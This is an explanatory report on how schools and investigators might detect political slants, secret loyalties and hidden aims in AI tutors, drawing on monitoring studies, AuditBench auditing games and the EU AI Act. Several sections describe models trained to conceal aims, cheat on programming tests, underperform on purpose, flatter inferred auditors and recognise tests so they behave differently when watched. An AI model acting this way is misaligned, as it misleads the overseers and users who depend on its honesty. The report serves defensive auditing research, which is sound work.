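The best reference for comparison differs from the tutor as little as possible, apart from what is being tested. A tester might use the same model without the supplier's instructions, or the same tutor at an earlier date. With matched political prompts, the tester compares the tutor's answers about one side with its answers about the other.

### Watching one chatbot for changes

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, compare a chatbot's answers with its own earlier ones, without using an LLM judge. The tester chooses a sensitive subject and a few open questions about it. Kröger and Barkett used five questions per subject, written by GPT-4o. The tester asks the chatbot each question several times, stores the answers, and repeats this later.

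A program then converts each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It averages the lists in each batch and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. Even an unchanged chatbot will produce some difference, so to find out how much is normal, the program pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches, and repeats the measurement many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real batches, the program reports a change.

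Kröger and Barkett tried this on 650 pairs of batches from four models. In 454 pairs they altered the system prompt between batches, and in the other 196 they left it unchanged. The method detected 444 of the changes and raised five false alarms. Some of the altered prompts gave the model a religion. Others gave it sympathy for a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, and told it not to state this openly. The questions in those tests covered general matters such as economic inequality and what schools should teach, and never mentioned the theory. The method missed only one of those 186 changes.

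The method's weakness is that it needs answers from before the change. If a tutor has been slanted since launch, its later answers will match its earlier ones and the program will report no change. In one experiment, Kröger and Barkett used xAI's published Grok 4 prompt as the neutral version and wrote a conservative Christian variant, and the method detected the switch all 37 times. But the "neutral" prompt contained lines on media bias and political incorrectness much like those xAI had added in early July 2025. Monitoring that began with that prompt in place would have included its effects in the baseline.

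A tester also can't tell from an alarm what changed. Kröger and Barkett warn that even a typing error in the system prompt can produce a detectable difference. They tested only changes to system prompts, so the method may do better or worse when a developer retrains the model or an operator changes its sources. A tester who checks an unchanged chatbot every day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about once every 20 days, so frequent checks would need a stricter threshold.

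Political answers can also change for innocent reasons. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' ratings over 30 days before the 2026 US midterm elections. It lists model updates, changes in how the company routes requests, and news and opinion found through web search among the possible causes of change. The study compares the change between days with the difference between two runs on the same day. Any monitor could copy this useful check, but it cannot show whether a change came from a secret instruction or from the news.

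*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that a tester can use to learn what has changed. The method gives two models the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a sentence describing how the two models differ. A second language model then scores how well each of several new answers fits that description, without being told which model wrote it. The method keeps only the descriptions that reliably separate the two models, after correcting for the large number of descriptions tried.

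As a test, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the method four times for each persona, and every run produced at least one description that matched it. On average, 65% of the prompt groups on other subjects revealed the planted persona. The researchers had picked these personas because they show up clearly in ordinary writing. An instruction that affects only lessons about strikes would leave little trace in answers about anything else, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method detects narrow agendas.

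A full comparison like this takes many requests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a lighter monitor, which sends a fixed set of prompts and checks whether the pattern of answers has shifted. A school authority could run such a monitor continually and run the full comparison only when it detects a shift.

A bias can survive a change of model, though not always at the same strength. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. The developers had retired two, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth had kept its name and still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium was about a fifth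 smaller. The models that replaced the other three also showed the premium, at different sizes. If political slants behave like this bias, a school can expect a slant it has measured to persist in the next version of its tutor, but it will need to test again to learn how strong the slant is.

### Biases that a model leaves out of its reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but a tester who reads it can still miss a slant. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), shows why. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer and received two applications that were financially identical, but one had an added sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Claude approved one and rejected the other, without citing religion as a reason in either explanation. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debts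 as an overwhelming concern, while in the approval it said that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

The researchers' program uses a language model to suggest features that might influence a decision, so they did not have to guess in advance that religion mattered. The program gives the model a small sample of the applications, without any decisions. For each suggested feature, it then writes two versions of every application, one with the feature and one without. Another model discards suggestions whose versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the suggestions.

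The program then submits both versions and finds the cases where the decision flips. If the feature has no effect, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other, so a clear imbalance is evidence of a bias. The program also checks the model's reasoning in the flipped cases, and reports the bias as unmentioned only if the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of them. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of its flipped cases.

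The researchers ran this on seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the unmentioned biases favoured women or ethnic minorities, which matches what earlier researchers had found when they tested hiring decisions by hand. The program also found biases nobody had been looking for. One model preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it, and two preferred loan applications written in a formal tone. The effects were mostly between two and six percentage points.

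Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases. The program found 30 in the other six models and ruled out 27 of them for Grok, 17 because the effect was not statistically clear and 10 because Grok mentioned the feature. Grok brought up applicants' likely race and similar details far more often than the other models, which makes its reasoning more open but does not make its decisions fairer.

In the part of the study closest to a hidden agenda, the researchers planted the biases themselves. They told a Gemma model in its system prompt to favour or penalise a certain feature and, in half of the cases, to keep this out of its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%) and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because it wrongly classed the feature as one the model had mentioned.

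The same approach should work on a tutor that marks essays. The program could vary the pupil's name, the newspaper the pupil quotes or the party whose policy the pupil defends, and compare the marks. Arcuschin and colleagues expect the method to extend to free-form answers if another measure, such as a judge's score, replaces the yes-or-no decision, but that would bring back the judge's errors. The program can find only biases that its language model suggests. It also doesn't establish whether a factor is unfair, since a teacher may have good reason to give a formal essay a higher mark.

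### When a model adjusts to the tester

A model may not treat the tester as a neutral party. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that six leading models gave very different political answers depending on who seemed to be asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear.

The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions that had most divided Democrats and Republicans in American opinion surveys. Each model answered every question with no introduction, and again after a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The researchers then checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. For 30 of the questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

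| Who appears to be asking | Questions on which the six models were closer to Democrats | How often models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Models apparently infer who is asking even when a question has no introduction. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the 353 usable replies named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the results by no more than five points for any model. This would be expected if the models had already inferred a similar asker, but the introduction may also have had little effect because it contained no politics.

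The shift towards Republican answers could also be obedience rather than flattery, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models with the strongest Democratic lean moved furthest, whereas models committed to a position should have resisted more. They concede that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes. A correlation across six models is weak evidence either way. A model can also correctly guess what an asker wants without the guess affecting its answer.

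On either explanation, earlier audits measured less than they seemed to. Törnberg and Schimmel found the same left-wing lean as those audits in all six models, on three questionnaires. One was the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz that places people on a left-right scale and an authoritarian-libertarian one. That quiz has more right-wing statements than left-wing ones, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored to the right. But the usual score describes how a model answers someone who looks like a researcher, and it poorly predicts what a conservative user will read. The *Washington Post*'s 30-word limit and the Center for AI Safety's choices between policies may also have looked like tests to the models, although neither organization checked for this.

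More encouragingly for schools, the answers to those 30 questions were almost the same when the asker claimed to be a student doing civics homework as when they gave no introduction. This small result suggests that an ordinary audit may be a fair guide to what a tutor tells a pupil who gives no hint of their politics. Such an audit may be misleading for a pupil whose earlier conversations have revealed their family's views, so field audits in users' own accounts are valuable.

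*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used more natural conversations, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Across 7,500 conversations, the six AI systems tested handled abortion very differently. GPT took a position that matched each user's view, while Google's Gemma declined to take one with anybody. Claude gave its view to 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok shifted its position towards the user's only when the user was conservative. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user.

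An average can hide this kind of difference. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. Its average position had hardly moved, so an audit that reported only each version's average would have missed this change.

A single score also doesn't show which positions a model will refuse to argue. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays on the statements in the Political Compass Test, first with no role and then in eight extreme political roles. With no role, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 had nearly the same score, close to the centre. In the extreme roles, GPT-4's essays covered 45% of the test's political map and DeepSeek-V2's covered only 6%, a difference that a debating class would notice.

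These findings suggest that testers should vary who appears to be asking as deliberately as they vary the question, and count refusals as results. They should also write some questions the way a pupil would, with no answer options or word limits. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds that a question's wording and assumptions can carry political signals even when the user says nothing about politics.

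Deliberate concealment would be harder to deal with. If models can already recognise a survey from its format, a developer with a hidden agenda could train one to answer evenly whenever a question looks like a test. An operator could write an instruction that applies only to one town's pupils, or only in the week before an election. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that comparing models through an API can reveal only differences that appear in their outputs. A tester whose questions never trigger the instruction would see no distortion from it, even in thousands of answers.

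## Investigating a model for a hidden aim

A developer can investigate its own model more thoroughly than an outsider can. It can read the model's internal activity during an answer, or retrain a copy and watch what changes. These methods, called white-box tests, might expose an aim that no outsider's question triggers. In the largest comparison so far, however, investigators found planted behaviours more often by prompting a model in unusual ways than by looking inside it.

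### Loyalty to a person or an institution

Much of this research is about secret loyalties, where a model secretly serves a person or institution. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that person or institution the model's principal. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

A hidden agenda need not involve a principal. A tutor secretly trained to favour one view of marriage has a hidden agenda but may not serve anybody in particular. A loyalty is harder to remove than a secret line in a system prompt, because training builds it into the model's weights.

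*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, describes two ways secret loyalties differ. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do for its principal. A secretly loyal AI tutor could fall anywhere on these two scales.

| | The model does one fixed thing | The model chooses what to do |
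|---|---|---|
| Active in few situations | Leaves the wage cut out of lessons on the Ellery strike | Picks whichever facts and questions best protect the dockers' employer in those lessons |
| Active in many situations | Adds a kind word about the president to every history answer | Looks for chances in any conversation to improve the pupil's opinion of the president |

Most of the slants a school is likely to encounter belong in the top row, because they affect only a few subjects. The essay's author worries most about loyalties with a broad scope, since a widely used model with such a loyalty could help a small group seize power.

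*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks systematic political bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. It ranks backdoors activated by a trigger phrase as more serious, and sophisticated secret loyalties as more serious still. This ranking makes sense for the paper's example of political bias, a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party. A tutor that misleads pupils only about one strike resembles a backdoored model, with an ordinary school topic as the trigger. It would be much harder to detect, because standard evaluations don't cover that strike.

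### Why defenders may have an advantage

Both experiments and Grok 4's searches for Musk's views are reasons to take the threat seriously. Researchers have already trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models, and black-box audits failed to detect them. Public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, but a secret one is designed to escape them, so *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls for technical defences.

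The paper considers the threat addressable because a secret loyalty always serves somebody, so investigators can list the likely principals (those the model might be serving) and test for each one. By contrast, an unwanted aim that a model picks up by accident during training could be almost anything. The LessWrong essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every technical insider who could tamper with training.

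The list of parties that a school tutor might secretly favor would probably be short. It might include the president, the governing party, the tutor's supplier, the developer's owner and a large local employer. An investigator could ask matched questions about each one and a comparable rival, but could still miss a bias that appears only on certain topics. For example, a tutor that favors the company that owns the local port might discuss that company fairly until somebody mentions a strike at the port.

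The essay also suggests using models from different developers to check one another, since one principal is unlikely to have influenced them all. This should work better for detecting a loyalty than a latent bias, because models from different developers can have the same bias. For example, models from several companies share a slant towards China when they answer in Chinese, so a panel of them could agree on a slanted answer. Developers that train on one another's output may also spread a slant, as the subliminal learning experiments suggest. The essay warns that the method fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other developer has a comparable model to check against.

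Its other three arguments concern the attacker:

- Defenders can plant the same kind of loyalty in a test model and study the traces it leaves. The author calls this a weak claim, because such traces may not exist.
- An attacker will probably use an AI research assistant to do the work and will have to give it instructions in plain language, which a company can log and read.
- A company that traces a loyalty to an employee can dismiss that person and retrain the model. This works less well against a foreign state.

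All three depend on an honest investigator inside the company. The essay lists company leaders among the most likely attackers and notes that they can bypass monitoring, so reading the logs would not help much if the people who control them had ordered the loyalty. The essay concludes only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, and its author is not confident that companies have the necessary safeguards.

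### Rehearsing an audit

If an investigator searches a commercial model for a hidden aim and finds nothing, the model may not have one or the search may have missed it. Researchers therefore practise with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model, another tries to identify it without being told what it is, and the first group checks the answer.

Much of the recent work starts from a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the system that grades it without doing what the graders want. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four human teams that then investigated the model found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

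That result is encouraging, but it concerns one model with one aim. In another game, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because players who have learned the secret cannot search for it again. Other researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can begin every game without knowing the secret.

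### Fifty-six models with something to find

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, published in February 2026, to compare many investigations under the same conditions. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives nothing but praise to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when a user asks about a specific law. The model closest to a slanted tutor subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

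For each of 14 behaviours, the researchers made four models, 56 in total. Two learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from example conversations demonstrating it. One of each pair then received mild training against admitting the behaviour, and the other received stronger training.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and write system prompts for it, and in most runs it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

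| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent has only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | The model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User messages, in batches | The model writes what a user might say, instead of a reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | The tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model finishes it | 51.6% |
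| The same three tools without batches | The agent must think of each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads the results of another auditing program's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tester alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three extra tools work because a model that has learned not to admit something as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes something else. For example, the model that praises Anthropic's staff invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it with ordinary chat.

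The same tools were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write every prompt itself. In the batch versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from trying many different prompts.

The 58.0% success rate is an average over models with very different results. Text completion in batches succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admitting the behaviour, and 82.6% on those with the stronger training. The overall rate therefore implies an average of only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. Text completion suits the first group because it prompts a model to write text like the documents it learned from. A developer with a real secret would have little reason to train a model on documents describing it, so the 31% figure is probably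 the better guide to how well the method would work on a deliberately slanted tutor.

The models that were hardest to investigate had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent identified 22.2% of these models' behaviours, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The scoring was also generous. An agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, whereas a school would have to investigate all ten. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. If secret loyalties are rare, most accusations could be false, just as most of an LLM judge's flags are wrong when few answers are slanted.

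### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its many layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. White-box tools are meant to turn activations into information an investigator can use, and AuditBench tested four kinds of these tools.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject, such as criticism of governments. A logit lens takes the activations from partway through the model and shows which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain words.

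The fourth kind, steering, changes the activations as well as reading them. To make a model more honest, the researchers compared its activations for an honest answer and a dishonest one, then added the difference while the model answered new questions. Another version used the difference in activations between prompts that tend to draw out a confession and ordinary prompts.

These tools did help with some models. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features related to AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy. With an activation oracle, the agent found the behaviour in 14 runs, but with each of two black-box tools it did so in 15.

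Averaged over all five white-box tools (counting steering as two), success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and received the milder training. On models with the stronger training, it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with ordinary chat. Honesty steering did especially badly, partly because it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have.

One likely reason for the weak results is that three of the tools worked from 50 fixed, general prompts. A model's activations may contain little about Russia while it answers a question about its goals. Likewise, a tutor's activations might show little sign of a hidden aim until a pupil asks about the strike.

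Comparisons like this can also make white-box tools look better than they are. *Pando* (2026) notes that an apparent gain may come from learning more through ordinary questioning, not from extra information inside the model. The benchmark controls for this by giving each method the same ten questions and answers, then asking it to predict the model's other decisions. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. This condition favours black-box methods, since a model with a hidden aim may not explain itself truthfully.

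### When a good tool does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave each tool's results directly to a language model and asked it whether the results contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test failed to improve the agent's investigations, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text completion tool, the agent never tried it. When the agent used prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway, which made the model no more likely to reveal anything.

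Other tools distracted the agent from what it would have found without them. Compared with ordinary chat, Petri's summaries improved its success at recognising a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But they reduced its success at identifying a model's strong concern for animals, from 60 to 37 of 64 runs. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri.

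Investigators can miss the right conclusion even when they have strong evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the listed test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Such a clue is easy to recognize for someone who already knows the secret, but an investigator has to think of the right explanation among many, and "this tutor mentions wages less often when the employer is a port" is not an obvious one to try.

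Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not the strongest model available even when they ran the tests.

### A check on the planted models

An auditing game is a fair test only if the model really has the behaviour the auditors are looking for. Kane, Jiao and colleagues checked this for 13 AuditBench models, which covered every planted behaviour except one, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They set two conditions in advance. The model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the original model, with the lower confidence limit of the difference above 20 percentage points.

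Seven of the 13 passed. Self-promotion and secret loyalty to Russia, the two most relevant to a slanted tutor, were among the six that failed. A model could fail either because it rarely showed the behaviour or because the original model showed it nearly as often. Flattery also failed, plausibly for the second reason, since ordinary chatbots flatter people too.

This does not show how far wrong the 58.0% success rate is, if it is wrong at all. Kane and colleagues checked versions based on Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B, which was used for the published success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested the Llama versions and found that each showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did, although that is an easier standard to meet. Their agent also reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models through ordinary chat, so at least those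 two behaviours were present.

The check makes the missed cases harder to interpret. Suppose a quarter of the Llama models barely showed their behaviour and the agent never identified it in them. The best tool's success rate on the remaining models would then be about 77%, and ordinary chat's would be about 47%. The tools would still rank in the same order, because all were tested on the same models. AuditBench is therefore better evidence about which tools work best than about how many real hidden aims an audit would catch.

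The result for secret loyalty may also depend on how Kane and colleagues measured it. Their judge scored answers on whether the conclusion favoured the Russian state, and gave zero to a balanced answer with a neutral conclusion. A model that left out Ukraine's best arguments but reached a neutral conclusion might also have scored zero.

Models with a planted aim can have other defects. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their original models sometimes continued past their answer and wrote the user's reply. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

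How well a model performs can affect how much of its planted bias an audit finds. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with a planted gender or race bias. One white-box tool found less of the gender bias in models that kept more of the original model's conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more of the race bias in models that were more accurate in their own field (+0.49). A tool's score on one set of planted models may therefore be a poor guide to its score on another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

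### Retraining part of a model to expose a tendency

Kane and colleagues did their check to prepare for testing a new method, limited-parameter fine-tuning. The method relies on the idea that a model should pick up a behaviour more easily if it already tends towards it.

The investigator writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and briefly trains a copy of the model on them, allowing only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights to change. A judge scores how strongly the copy then shows the behaviour. The investigator repeats the training with all of those weights free to change, and compares the two scores:

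*R* = *score with a small share of weights trained* ÷ *score with all of them trained*

If *R* is close to 1, the model needed only a little training to show the behaviour as strongly as it ever would. The investigator also needs a comparison, either a similar model that should not have the tendency or some unrelated behaviours. If the share of weights being trained is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

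The researchers first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when their system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten ways of coaxing the models into revealing the behaviour failed to distinguish them from clean models. After limited training with 5% of the weights, each of the five models showed its behaviour more strongly than its clean counterpart did.

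The method also distinguished the original Qwen model from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the check. The examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. To investigate the model that withheld help from people who might harm animals, the researchers used 200 examples of an assistant pushing vegan food on users who had asked for something else. For the model that opposed AI laws, whose behaviour was the closest of the seven to a political slant, they used examples that dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release advanced AI quickly.

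It also worked on tendencies that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two.

An investigator may suspect the subject of a tutor's slant but not know which questions bring it out. Training the tutor's model on examples of the suspected slant could help. If examples of blatant praise for a president changed the model much faster than they changed similar models, the investigator would have a reason to look further. The result would not show who had caused the tendency, because a latent bias inherited from state media might make the model learn just as quickly.

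The method needs access to the model's weights, or a training service that the developer has adapted for the purpose, and few schools could arrange either. The investigator must already suspect a particular behaviour, whereas AuditBench's agents started with no suspicion. A positive result does not show when the behaviour appears. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or wrongly reports one, and they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

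### Models that suspect a test

Methods that rely on a model's answers assume that it behaves much the same in a test as in use. That assumption is less reliable if the model can recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the research group Neo Research that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when someone is evaluating them.

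A model that detects signs of a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but a good result is then harder to interpret. For example, an AI tutor might give a balanced account of a strike when the user seems to be an inspector, and a different account to a pupil.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. They are mainly concerned with agents that carry out long tasks. Other AI systems often supervise these agents by reading their actions and written reasoning. An AI tutor's conversations are easier to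 record, but a record helps only if someone can recognise any slant in it.

An investigator can make a test harder for a model to recognize by replaying real pupils' questions, with the product's usual system prompt and the spelling mistakes left in. Limited-parameter fine-tuning is another option, since it exposed models that behaved well whenever they expected a review. But those models had an obvious cue in their instructions, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model that judges for itself whether it is being watched.

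## What disclosure and the law can require

Some slants are hard to find by testing but would be easy to find by reading. For example, someone who could read a tutor's system prompt would easily spot a line about strikes that slants the tutor's answers. Schools and governments could demand several measures that give outsiders more to read or compare, and each would expose some sources of slant and miss others.

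| Measure | Slant it could expose | Slant it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | A written instruction from the developer or operator | Anything the model learned in training or fetched from the web |
| Published behaviour specification, describing how the model should behave | A declared viewpoint, or answers that depart from the stated aim | An aim that the developer leaves out |
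| Summary of training data | Heavy use of one government's or publisher's text | Copies of that text on other sites; slants from post-training |
| Change log | A slant that begins with an update | A slant present since launch |
| Access for outside auditors | Potentially any, including an aim trained into the model | A narrow aim that no auditor thinks to look for |
| Retained conversation samples | Slants that depend on the pupil, on memory or on live sources | Slants on topics that pupils seldom raise |
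| Purchase from more than one vendor | A slant peculiar to one developer | A slant that many models share |

### Why a published prompt proves little on its own

In July 2025, Grok's published prompts misled readers by omitting the line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts and by not indicating that Grok 4 would search for Elon Musk's opinions. Even full disclosure of the prompt would not have revealed the searches, because the model had apparently learned this behavior in training.

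To catch a line missing from a published prompt, somebody has to check that the published text is the text in use. A user can ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions, but the operator can tell it to refuse or to recite a harmless version. A tester can also load the published prompt into the same model through the API and compare its answers with the live product's. Wang and colleagues tried something similar and got results that differed from the products', so a mismatch would not prove that the operator had hidden anything. The answers could also match despite a hidden line if the tester never asked about its subject.

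Better evidence would have to come from the supplier's servers. With each answer, the software could store a hash of the complete text it sends to the model. A hash is a short code that changes if even one letter of the text changes. An auditor could later assemble the published prompt, the conversation and any fetched pages, and check whether their hash matches the stored one. But a dishonest supplier could hash one text and send the model another, so the auditor would also need to inspect the software that records the hashes.

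The check has to cover the complete text because the developer may have placed other instructions above the supplier's own.

### What the other measures would add

A behaviour specification can help readers distinguish a latent bias from a hidden agenda. Anthropic publishes its instructions on political even-handedness, so when the Center for AI Safety found that Claude treated the two sides unequally, readers could see that the model fell short of the company's stated aim. However, a developer with a hidden agenda would leave that agenda out of the specification.

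The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they train on. This matters because a chatbot that has learned from state media repeats its claims without naming the newspaper. Hendrix (2026) calls this laundering in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. But a summary that listed only the main websites could easily miss state media text, because most of the state text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites. A developer that trains on another model's output should also name that model, since models in the subliminal learning experiments passed on preferences through text that looked harmless.

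Schools could use a change log to decide when to test again, since a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same, as ChatGPT-5's did. But a log that staff write by hand may leave out a change like the one made to Grok in May 2025, which bypassed xAI's review. Software that records every change automatically would be safer, though it would not record when the tutor's search tool starts fetching a new web page.

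Outside auditors need more access than they get by chatting with a model. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point out that in an earlier auditing exercise the teams that found a planted aim had the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only ask questions failed. The training data may have been the more useful of the two, because in AuditBench, tools for reading a model's internal activity added little. Someone auditing a school's AI tutor should therefore ask for the examples and rewards that the developer used in post-training, where a deliberate slant would probably leave the clearest record.

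Retained conversations show what pupils read, including the effects of memory and fetched pages. They could also settle disputes about answers that a company says it cannot reproduce. An auditor can build matched pairs from them by taking a pupil's real question, swapping the party or country, and sending the altered question to the same tutor with the same settings.

A school that buys from two developers can ask both tutors the same question and compare the answers. This might have revealed Grok's shift to the right in July 2025. It would not reveal the warmer treatment of China in Chinese-language answers, which *Model Audit* found in all nine of the newer models it tested. The school should also check that the two products are not built on the same model.

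### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and imposes lighter duties on some others, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

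Srivastav and colleagues cite a case they consider a direct violation. According to press reports, mental health support apps were instructed to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. A vulnerable user might well buy a drug as a result and be harmed.

The slanted Ellery lesson is a much weaker case. A secret instruction to turn pupils against strikers could count as a deceptive technique, but a pupil who thinks worse of the dockers has not obviously made a decision, let alone a harmful one. A slant before an election comes closer to meeting the Act's test, because a vote is a decision. But a regulator would struggle to show that the slant had affected any particular voter, since the covert argument in Velez and colleagues' experiment may have changed no votes. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, which could cover pupils, but that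 ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so intent matters less than the word "purposefully" suggests. A latent bias could therefore fall under the ban in principle, though an accidental omission is hard to describe as a technique. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

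### Which school uses count as high-risk

The Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding who is admitted to a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. All four involve judgements about pupils rather than what pupils are taught.

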